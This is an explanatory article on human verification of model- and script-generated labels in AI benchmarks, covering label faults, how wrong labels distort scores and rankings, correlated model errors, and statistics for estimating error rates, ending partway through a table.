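# Human verification of automatically generated labels in AI benchmarks and training data

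## What automatic annotations are and what it means to verify them

Human verification of automatic annotations means having people check the answers, explanations and step-by-step judgements that software has supplied for items in an AI dataset. An annotation is information attached to a data item for scoring or training a model. It is automatic if a model, a script or a set of existing software tests produced it and no person decided that particular item. The datasets are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models, and training sets. The same annotations often end up in both.

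### From a label to a score

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, describe a standard benchmark as a set of tasks, a reference answer for each, and a procedure that checks a model's output against that answer. The reference answer is also called a reference label or answer key. For a multiple-choice question, the check compares two letters. For a numerical question, it may allow some tolerance. For free text, a second model, called a judge, often decides whether the output and the reference answer mean the same thing. The score is the share of items that pass.

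Ye and colleagues, who work on medical calculations, write y* for the answer a conscientious physician would give and ŷ for the benchmark's label, which they treat as an estimate of y*. A model's score over n items is (1/n) Σ 1[the model's answer to item i matches ŷᵢ]. This score measures agreement with the labels, which is the same as accuracy only where the labels are correct.

Developers can also use the same label for training, where, in Ye and colleagues' words, "the yardstick becomes a teacher". Supervised training adjusts the model until it tends to reproduce the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a rule compares the answer with the label and returns a reward (for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise), and training makes rewarded answers more likely. If the label is wrong, a test that uses it mismeasures what the model can do, and training on it teaches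 the model the wrong answer.

An invented item shows the kinds of annotation that can hang on one question.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A clinic opens at 8:30. One patient goes in every 20 minutes, the first at opening time. When does the seventh patient go in? |
| Reference label | 10:30 |
| Rationale | The seventh patient goes in six intervals after the first. Six intervals of 20 minutes make 120 minutes, and two hours after 8:30 is 10:30. |
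| Step 1 of a model's solution | "The seventh patient goes in after seven intervals, which is 140 minutes." Step label: incorrect |
| Step 2 | "140 minutes is 2 hours and 20 minutes." Step label: correct |
| Step 3 | "So the seventh patient goes in at 10:50." Step label: incorrect |

A rationale is a written explanation or chain of reasoning that goes with an answer. A step label is a judgement on whether one step of a longer solution, or one action in a sequence, is correct. Of the parts in the table, a benchmark that grades only final answers needs just the reference label. Each part can also be wrong on its own. For example, a correct answer of 10:30 could come with a rationale that reaches it through two mistakes that cancel out.

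### How annotations arise without a person

The most direct way to produce annotations automatically is to ask a model. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a structured summary of a subject and had each write test questions with reference answers, 16,669 items in all. A model can also extract facts from existing documents. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models read the PDFs of conference papers and extracted the examples for a test of whether other models can predict experimental results.

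A script can supply labels when a rule determines the answer. For *XL²Bench*, a test of reading very long documents, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) took a paper's title as the answer and generated a question asking for it. Many pipelines use a model and then a script. In MedCalc-Bench, the medical benchmark that Ye and colleagues audited, GPT-4 extracted clinical facts from patient notes and scripts computed a score from them.

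Rules also produce labels in datasets of response pairs, where one response is marked as better. A builder can take a good response, insert an error, and mark the altered copy as worse without anyone reading either. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, inspected suspicious items from seven benchmarks by hand and found that such construction rules and automatic checks were the most common source of bad labels. In one pair, the answer marked as better claims that women customarily take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Land and Bikel trace that label to an automatic judge that favoured longer answers.

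In programming, benchmark builders take labels from a project's history. SWE-bench and its successors start from a change that developers made to a code repository and ask a model to solve the problem that the change addressed. The project's tests serve as the answer key, so the model's code counts as correct if they pass.

Answer keys don't cover the intermediate steps of a solution, so labeling those steps takes a less obvious method. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a solver can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they had a model write N continuations of the solution from that step and counted the number K that ended at the known answer. The "hard" label is 1 if K is at least one and 0 otherwise, and the "soft" label is the fraction K/N.

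Both the hard and soft labels are noisy. A step so poor that only one continuation in ten recovers from it still passes the hard rule with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is about 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often as N grew, which they attributed to false positives. The soft label does not drift upward as N grows, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating K/N as the true success rate, because repeating the sampling could give a different K. With eight continuations and a true rate of one half, K/N has a standard deviation of about 0.18. *MM-PRM* (2025) recommends tree search over possible continuations as a steadier alternative.

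Sampling also measures something slightly different from what a person judges. In the clinic example, the arithmetic in step 2 is sound, so a human reader would pass it. A sampler would probably fail it, because most continuations from there end at 10:50. If one of the eight continuations happened to correct the earlier slip and reach the right answer, the hard rule would mark step 1 as good.

### Writing, verifying, correcting and adjudicating

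People can enter this process at several points, in jobs that differ in cost and in what they can reveal. Labeling from scratch means answering an item that has no answer yet. Verification means judging whether an existing annotation is right. Correction means replacing a wrong annotation with a right one, and adjudication means settling a disagreement between two reviewers or between a reviewer and a model. If the answer key to the clinic question said 10:50, a verifier would only have to reject it, while a corrector would have to supply 10:30. If a second reviewer thought 10:50 was right, someone would have to adjudicate.

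Verifying an answer can take less skill than producing one. For the research-prediction test, 16 hired computer science and electronic engineering students trained on 50 warm-up examples, then checked the extracted test items against the papers. They rewrote faulty examples and deleted those with fabricated results or unfair comparisons. The people who took the test as a human baseline had much more expertise in their fields. Only the 1,585 test items were checked, not the 6,000 training items.

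In practice, these jobs often overlap. Ni and colleagues removed stock phrases from the model-written answers in XL²Bench, reported answers that did not fit the text, and had the model try again. A person wrote the answer only if the model still failed. Checking can also require solving the whole problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, all with questions that people had written or adapted. The official solutions for one of them, CritPt, were not available, so the auditors derived the reference answers independently.

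*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used adjudication to re-examine four datasets that record whether a text is faithful to its source. Where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two experts independently relabelled the example without seeing that label or the models' answer. The experts agreed on 75.7% of these 222 examples, and on 93.2% after discussing their disagreements. Hiding the existing label guards against anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a suggested answer.

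### Three kinds of fault

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the model may be wrong. If it is not, the error has one of three sources, and each needs a different fix.

The reference label may be wrong, as with a key of 10:50 for the clinic question. The item may also be ill-posed, meaning that a reader can't determine a single answer from it. The clinic question would be ill-posed without the words "the first at opening time". One item in the MedCalc-Bench audit asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Replacing the key with another number would not fix that item. It needs to be reworded or removed, or given a key that accepts "cannot be determined".

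In the remaining case, the question and key are both fine but the grader misjudges the answer. A grader that looks for the exact string "10:30" would reject "half past ten", and one that accepts any response containing "10:30" would pass a solution that mentions that time but concludes 10:50. Ansari and colleagues found a false rejection in PHYBench, a physics benchmark. The problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls that carry a fourth. A model answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball, and the key gives √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the automatic grader, which measures how much two expressions differ in form, gave the answer zero.

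How often each fault occurs depends heavily on the grader. In the physics audit, grader errors dominated on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders. On UGPhysics, where a judge model assists, 18 of the 22 audited cases were caused by a faulty question or key, and only three by the grader. On these benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, so they could not detect graders that accept wrong answers.

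*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark that grades code by running tests, lists programming tasks whose tests check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass, and tasks where correct code fails. In one task where correct code fails, the instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another. In another, a test did not run because a component was missing from the test environment, and the grader recorded a failure. When tests serve as the answer key, a wrong label and a faulty grader are hard to tell apart because the same software is both the key and the grader.

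*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) classifies faults slightly differently, as bad keys, bad grading, ambiguity, and items that test the wrong skill. An item tests the wrong skill if, for example, success depends on a quirk of format, and its label can still be correct. Any of these faults can raise or lower a model's score. As *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out, a flawed item can penalise a valid answer nobody anticipated or reward a model for matching a mistake.

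### Why builders automate, and why it is circular

People use automatic annotation mostly to save time and money. A useful comparison between models needs many items, and in a specialised field each one may take an expert a long time to label. A physician labelling a medical score may have to read a patient's chart and exercise clinical judgement. Ye and colleagues note that physician hours, unlike GPU hours, can't be scaled up on demand. Nahum and colleagues estimate that a label from a language model costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one from a person. Wang and colleagues built a set of step-labelled solutions four times the size of PRM800K, the best-known set with human step labels, without paying anyone to read the steps.

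Evaluation becomes circular when models help write the tests used to judge models. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that because it ranks models against one another, errors in the answer key affect them all equally and don't change the ranking. It also argues that the model that wrote the answers, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline, so wrong answers in the key should be detectable when at least one strong model disagrees with them. The tested models strongly disagreed with one another on only 0.7% of items.

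That defence works only if models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key. Models weaker than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company, because they got credit for repeating its mistakes. Stronger models lost credit wherever they were right and the key was wrong. So errors in a model-written key may not affect all models equally, and agreement among models is weak evidence that the key is right.

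Zheng and colleagues found that models had a measurable but usually modest advantage in accuracy on questions written by their own company's models over questions written by other companies' models. They made this comparison after automatic filters for ambiguous wording and suspect answers had removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of items, depending on which model wrote them. The comparison tests for favouritism between companies, so it would not detect an error that every company's models share.

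Answer keys written by people also contain errors. In the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues examined, between 6% and 21% of the sampled labels were wrong. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, unchanged in later benchmarks that had copied its items. Automatic labels are therefore best compared with the human labels a builder could realistically get.

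What it means to verify a label depends partly on who checks it. *Peerify* (2026), a test of whether models can check claims in peer reviews, reports that its automatic labels matched a careful human consensus on 271 of 300 claims (90.3%). Paid crowd workers would set a very different standard. On the disputed examples in Nahum and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed with one another no better than chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of about zero (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The two experts reached 0.49 before they talked and 0.85 after. GPT-4 scored 0.57 and PaLM2, a Google model, 0.70, but those figures measure each model's agreement with itself under four wordings of the instructions, and a model can make the same mistake under all four.

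## How wrong labels change a measured score

If some labels are wrong, a score mixes agreement with right labels and agreement with wrong ones, and a little algebra separates the two.

### The basic formula

Let e be the label error rate, meaning the share of items whose reference label is wrong. Let a be the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and let w be the probability that the model gives the key's wrong answer on a mislabelled item. The measured accuracy is then

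m = (1 − e)a + ew

A perfect model matches the key on every correctly labelled item (a = 1) and never gives a wrong answer (w = 0), so it scores 1 − e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it scores 90%. A model can score higher only by repeating wrong labels. Because a can't exceed 1, a measured score of m requires w to be at least (m − 1 + e)/e. A model that scores 95% on the same benchmark must therefore have repeated at least half of the wrong labels.

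A faulty answer key can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a fraction e of the items are mislabelled and the model's accuracy on the other items is a. On the mislabelled items, it gives the key's wrong answer with probability w and the right answer with probability c. Its score is (1 − e)a + ew under the faulty key and (1 − e)a + ec under a corrected one, so the faulty key changes its score by e(w − c). The score rises if the model gives the key's wrong answer more often than the right one on mislabelled items, and falls if it gives it less often. This explains why a model-written key raised the scores of weaker models and lowered those of stronger ones in the test by Kim and colleagues.

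### When the ranking reverses

If two models have the same w, the second term of the formula cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the measured gap is (1 − e) times the gap on correctly labelled items. At e = 0.10, a true lead of 4 points is measured as 3.6. The better model still ranks first, but a builder needs roughly a quarter more items to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

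Classifiers can keep the same ranking even when many of the labels used to score them are wrong. For *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), one author read 250 social-service notes without seeing the labels a model had given them. The author and the model agreed on the client's main need in only 69% of the notes. The classifiers' scores changed when measured against the author's labels, but their order stayed the same. Because only one person read the notes, some of the disagreement may be that person's own error.

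The order can change when w differs. Model B, the worse model on correctly labelled items, outranks model A when

e(w_B − w_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

The left side is what B gains by repeating more wrong labels, and the right side is what A gains by answering more of the other items correctly. In this invented example, 10% of the labels are wrong:

| | Accuracy on correctly labelled items (a) | Rate of repeating wrong labels (w) | Points from correctly labelled items | Points from mislabelled items | Measured accuracy |
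|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.833 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.050 | 0.842 |

Model B ranks first even though it is four points worse on items where the key is right. The inequality implies that the two models tie when the label error rate equals the gap in a divided by the sum of the gaps in a and w. For this pair, that rate is 0.04/0.49, or about 8.2%, and A ranks first below it.

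By the same algebra, wrong labels alone can't produce a measured lead larger than e, because two values of w can't differ by more than 1. On a benchmark with 3% wrong labels, a lead of five points therefore reflects a real difference on the correctly labelled items, apart from sampling error. Wrong labels alone could produce a lead of half a point, because a difference of 0.17 in w is enough to create it.

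### Why a model repeats a wrong label

A model matches a wrong label only when it misses the item and picks the same wrong answer as the key. If a model is right 85% of the time on four-option questions and its mistakes are independent of the key's, it misses 15% of the mislabelled items and picks the key's wrong option on a third of those, so w is 0.05. With free-text answers, w would be closer to zero because there are many more possible wrong answers.

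A value like model B's 0.50 therefore requires some link between the model's mistakes and the key's. Developers create one when they train the model on labels with the same pattern of errors as the test. Contamination creates another, because a model trained on the test items and their answers can recall a wrong answer as easily as a right one. A third exists when the tested model is related to the model that wrote the key, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

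### A score of 98.8% when 10.5% of labels are wrong

RVL-CDIP shows how large w can become when training and test labels share their errors. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from an archive of tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice, and is the standard test for document classification. Its labels are the archive's own tags, which library staff probably assigned by hand.

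Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a check of every page by seven undergraduate volunteers over about two years. The project lead reviewed every page that the volunteers rejected or were unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages, about 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters.

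The highest published score on this benchmark is 98.8%. The label error rate on the 40,000 test pages is 10.8%, so a classifier that never repeated a wrong label could score at most 89.2%. To reach 98.8%, a model must repeat at least 89% of the wrong labels, even if it gets every other page right. Leaving out pages that fit several categories, where the archive's tag is defensible, lowers the 89% only to 87%. The score therefore measures how closely the model reproduces the archive's tagging, including its mistakes, and is not evidence that document classification is nearly solved.

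Larson and Leach also measured w directly. On the 1,166 test pages for which they could assign a corrected category, LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the image of a page, gave the old wrong label 75.8% of the time and the correct one 15.7%. A simple linear classifier working from word counts gave the old label 56.8% of the time and the correct one 34.6%.

Correcting the test set reversed the ranking of two models. Scored against the archive's tags, LayoutLMv3 led a linear classifier that combined word counts with image features, 94.8% to 93.1%. After Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and removed the pages they could not correct, the linear classifier led 94.8% to 94.6%. That margin is small, and the linear classifier's figure comes from a single training run. When both models were retrained on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, so its poor result came from what it had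 learned from the original training labels.

The errors are easy to learn because they are consistent. Of the pages labelled "letter" that the reviewers relabelled, 84% were memos, and a model trained on thousands of such pages learns to call that kind of memo a letter. A placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" also recurs in the collection, usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called all 54 copies in the test set advertisements, including 11 with a different label.

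Two other features of the collection help a model repeat wrong labels. First, 92% of pages bear an identification code stamped on them during the litigation, which reveals a page's place in the archive and so gives a clue to its tag. Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages to see how much the models used them. Image classifiers lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages with no clear correct category, against 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. Second, about 35% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, a form of contamination.

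Models that never trained on RVL-CDIP provide a check on this explanation. Jev 1.13, one such model, chooses among the category names. It scored 72.1% from the page images, and 79.0% after Larson and Leach removed the 4,719 pages with wrong or unsettled labels. These scores imply that it matched the archive's label on about 21% of the removed pages. The same calculation gives about 77% for LayoutLMv3.

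The exact error rate depends on the reviewers' definitions, because RVL-CDIP's creators never published any. Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria and concede that the line between a letter and a memo is often unclear. Some of the 10.5% error rate therefore reflects differing conventions, and a model that follows the archive's convention isn't necessarily wrong. Differing conventions can't explain the largest group of errors, which are pages that fit no category.

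### The 2021 experiment on rankings

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested how many wrong labels it takes to change which model is best, mainly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections with human labels. An algorithm called confident learning flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each one. For 2.9% of the retained ImageNet images, most of the workers preferred a specific different label.

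Correcting the wrong labels barely changed how 34 ImageNet models ranked on the whole test set. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much simpler network, went from last to first. The larger models were better at predicting the wrong labels.

Northcutt and colleagues then simulated a noisier benchmark by randomly removing correctly labelled images from the test set, which raised the share of mislabelled ones, and recalculated each model's expected accuracy. The larger models scored higher throughout on the original labels. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the mislabelled share reached about 9%, some six points above its starting level. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 also overtook the larger VGG-19 after the mislabelled share rose by five points.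 Past those levels, a developer who sees only the original labels would choose the wrong model.

The two ResNets tie when mislabelled images make up 9% of the total, so ResNet-18's lead on those images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest (0.91/0.09).

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" found that overall model rankings held on the existing test sets, though later papers tend to cite it as proof that label errors reorder leaderboards. Rankings reversed only on the mislabelled images and in a simulation, which assumes that a noisier dataset would contain more errors of the same kind. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet labels, and the corrected label was the alternative that the algorithm proposed. This gave ResNet-50, and probably similar networks, an advantage on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th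 to second on those images.

The RVL-CDIP audit avoids this problem because people read every page, whether or not a model had disagreed with its label. It also found that the more accurate model repeated more wrong labels. In both studies, though, the models had trained on labels with the same errors as the test. Language models usually haven't trained on a benchmark's labels, so unless the test has leaked, a high w must have another cause.

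### When the labelling model and the tested model err together

Wrong labels change a score most directly when the model under test writes the answer key. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by keeping human-written questions and having each of seven models write the key used to score it. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, so that easier and harder tests could be compared. A model's relative score was 0.092 higher in mathematics and 0.055 higher in language understanding under its own key than under a human key.

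Yuan and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from questions in its own writing style and from questions on topics it chose. Both effects were much smaller than the effect of wrong labels, at 0.02 to 0.025 in mathematics and under 0.01 in language understanding. They attribute 67% of the inflation in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, which in mathematics exceeds the total inflation they observed (0.103), so the effects overlap. Even so, most of the advantage comes from a model repeating its own mistakes.

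Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that when models wrote the test material for machine translation and also graded the translations, each model ranked itself first.

A model can score higher against another model's labels than against expert labels if the two models learned from some of the same data. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae and discs on 76 MRI scans against expert outlines and against those of a second model, which had trained on some of the same expert labels as the first. The Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines, was 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the second model.

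Using the model's outlines as the reference also changed the comparison between groups of patients. Scores within each age group varied about a quarter as much as they did against the expert outlines, so a tiny difference between age groups became statistically significant. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age. Eleven were significant against the model's outlines, all for age, and none against the experts'.

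There is evidence that taking the labelling model from a different family than the tested models reduces shared errors, but not by much. Besides the leaderboard described earlier, Kim and colleagues examined a second one with 349 models, on questions with up to ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to that agreement, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5.

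*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that errors among 17 models that answer questions about images had a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. These correlations were so high that the 17 models provided about as much information as three independent voters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of family makes so little difference. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true-or-false claims, and looked at how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that happens at the rate

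p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the first model writes the key and the second takes the test, this rate is ew from the basic formula, restricted to false claims. Dividing it by p₁, the labelling model's error rate, gives w.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and let w be the probability that one accepts a false claim given that the other does. If their errors are independent, w is 0.20. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and measured average correlations of 0.26 between models of different families and 0.36 between models of the same family. Those correlations would raise w to about 0.41 and 0.49. Using models from different families instead of the same family therefore removes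 less than a third of the increase in w above 0.20.

In their data, two models from the same family accepted the same 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families accepted the same 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the difference reversed, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The labelling model's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. If the tested model accepts 20% of false claims, it and a labeller from another family that accepts 30% would both accept about 10.8% of them. With a labeller from the same family that accepts 20%, the overlap would be 9.8%.

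Some results show no family effect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude, and errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. Errors were still correlated between families, so this is not evidence that the models fail independently. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares four families on tests that each family had generated, and no family consistently did better on its own tests. However, it compares each family's average accuracy with the average of the others, so a family that is weak overall could benefit from its own tests without this showing in the figures.

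Family may be only a crude guide to which models answer alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts by testing how well each pair's texts compress together, after allowing for length and mix of characters. Pairs whose texts had less structure in common tended to give the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks tested. The association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22), but it held after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The comparison needs no answer key, so a builder could use it to choose a labelling model.

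Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They have two models judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the result looks the same as if both were right. At worst, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove an error in at least 11%.

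### Why errors on hard items matter more near the ceiling

As models improve, the same rate of wrong labels accounts for a larger share of their measured errors, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but still loses points on mislabelled items. The table shows this for a benchmark with 3% wrong labels and a model that gives the same wrong answer as the label on a fifth of those items.

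| Accuracy on correctly labelled items | Measured score | Share of marked mistakes that fall on mislabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 20% |
| 98% | 95.7% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 97.1% | 83% |

Rankings become easier to reverse for the same reason. A model that is right on 70% of the correctly labelled items could outrank one that is right on 80% only if their values of w differed by more than 3, which is impossible. A difference of about 0.33 is enough for a model at 98% to outrank one at 99%.

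Wrong labels usually aren't spread evenly over a benchmark. They are more common among the items that strong models are marked wrong on, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the key is mistaken. Builders often make a benchmark harder by discarding every item that current models can answer, which concentrates the errors further. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a builder drops the 800 items on which every model matches the key. If 25 of the mislabelled items are among the remaining 200, the label error rate rises from 3% to 12.5%.

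In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much the share of wrong labels rises when one keeps only the images that classifiers get wrong. The study used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice since the original release. By the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the figure was 61%. This filter kept about one in five of the mislabelled images but only about one in sixty of the correctly labelled ones. Each time Guo made the filter strict enough to halve the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

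Only 11% of the surviving images were hard in the way a benchmark builder intends, meaning that they were correctly labelled images of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers could identify. When Guo tested the classifiers on new crops of the surviving images, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. For these models, w on the surviving images is close to zero, so the wrong labels lower their scores and almost never raise them. Another model can outscore them on such a benchmark by giving wrong labels that they correctly avoided.

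ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built with this kind of filter, has the same problem. For 32% of its images from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct. Guo found that correcting these answers moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

ImageNet's labels come from people, and Guo did not test answer keys written by models. The effect could well be stronger with model-written keys, since a labelling model is also more likely to be wrong on hard items.

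Filtering a benchmark for images that a classifier got wrong does not always leave many wrong labels. ImageNet-A was filtered this way, but people then selected clear pictures of a single object from the remaining images. One annotator relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels and found 10% of them wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's filter to the ImageNet validation images without the human selection, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong.

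## Estimating how many labels are wrong

The formulas for distorted scores all depend on e, the label error rate, which a builder rarely knows in advance. Builders usually estimate it by having people check a random sample of items and counting the wrong labels.

### From a checked sample to an interval

In a random draw, every item has the same chance of selection. The first 100 items in a file are not a random sample, and neither are 100 items that a reviewer finds easy. The builder should also decide beforehand what counts as wrong, and should include ill-posed items because their labels distort scores too.

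Suppose reviewers check 100 items and find 8 wrong labels. The best single estimate is 8%, but a different 100 items from the same dataset might have contained 5 or 12. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For a proportion, the Wilson interval is a standard choice. If p is the share of wrong labels in the sample, n is the number of items checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

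[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 8 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 4.1% to 15.0%. If many builders drew samples and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

That range is too wide for the builder to rely on a two-point gap between models. Under the earlier inequality for rankings, if 4.1% of labels are wrong, those labels alone could create the gap only if one model repeated them 49 percentage points more often than the other. At 15%, a difference of 13 points is enough. The builder can't tell from the sample which case applies.

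Finding no errors in 100 items doesn't show that all the labels are correct. If 3% of all labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time. The simpler formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there are no errors at all. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Reviewers would have to check 189 items without finding an error to bring the upper end below 2% and so rule out wrong labels as the entire cause of a two-point lead.

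Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many items.

| Wrong labels found | Items checked | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 8 | 100 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 32 | 400 | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| 128 | 1,600 | 6.8% to 9.4% |

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If a share e of the labels are wrong, and reviewers catch a share s of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject a share f of the correct ones, the rate they report approaches se + f(1 − e) as they check more items. A reported rate of 4% could therefore come from a true rate of 8% and reviewers who miss half of the wrong labels, or from a true rate of 1% and reviewers who reject 3% of the correct ones.

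### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many audits report raw agreement, the share of items on which a reviewer's label matches the automatic one, instead of an error rate. Subtracting raw agreement from 100% gives the label error rate only if the reviewer is always right.

Two labellers who guess will also match sometimes, especially if both choose the same label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

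κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them independently of the other. For each label, the two labellers' shares are multiplied, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Fleiss's kappa, from the earlier crowd-worker comparison, has the same scale and extends the idea to more than two people.

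In this invented example, a script marks 100 model answers as pass or fail, and a person marks the same answers without seeing the script's verdicts.

| | Failures common | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark pass | 45 | 89 |
| Both mark fail | 45 | 1 |
| Script passes, person fails | 5 | 5 |
| Script fails, person passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 50% | 88.7% |
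| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Although raw agreement is the same in both columns, the script in the right-hand one caught only one of the six answers that the person marked as failing. Kappa reflects this difference, but it also depends on how common each label is. A kappa from a dataset with few failures therefore isn't comparable with one from a balanced dataset, even if the script and the person disagree equally often.

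Neither raw agreement nor kappa can detect a mistake that both labellers make. If the script and the person accept the same ten wrong answers and agree on everything else, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. Shared mistakes are likely when the reviewer has seen the label, or when the guidelines lead people and models to the same misreading.

A single error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one type of item. Suppose a benchmark has 900 look-up questions with 2% wrong labels and 100 unit conversions with 62% wrong. Its overall error rate is only 8%, and a random sample of 100 items would contain only about ten conversions. A builder who suspects such a pattern can draw a separate sample from each type, report each rate, and weight the rates by each type's share of the benchmark to get the overall rate.

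### What the Peerify audit measured

*Peerify* gives a full table of agreements and disagreements for its 300 audited claims, so its kappa is easy to check. Each label records whether a reviewer's claim about a paper is supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine.

| Automatic label | People: supported | People: partially | People: not supported | People: not determined | Total |
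|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 65 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 69 |
| Partially supported | 8 | 102 | 7 | 0 | 117 |
| Not supported | 2 | 3 | 69 | 2 | 76 |
| Not determined | 2 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 77 | 107 | 78 | 38 | 300 |

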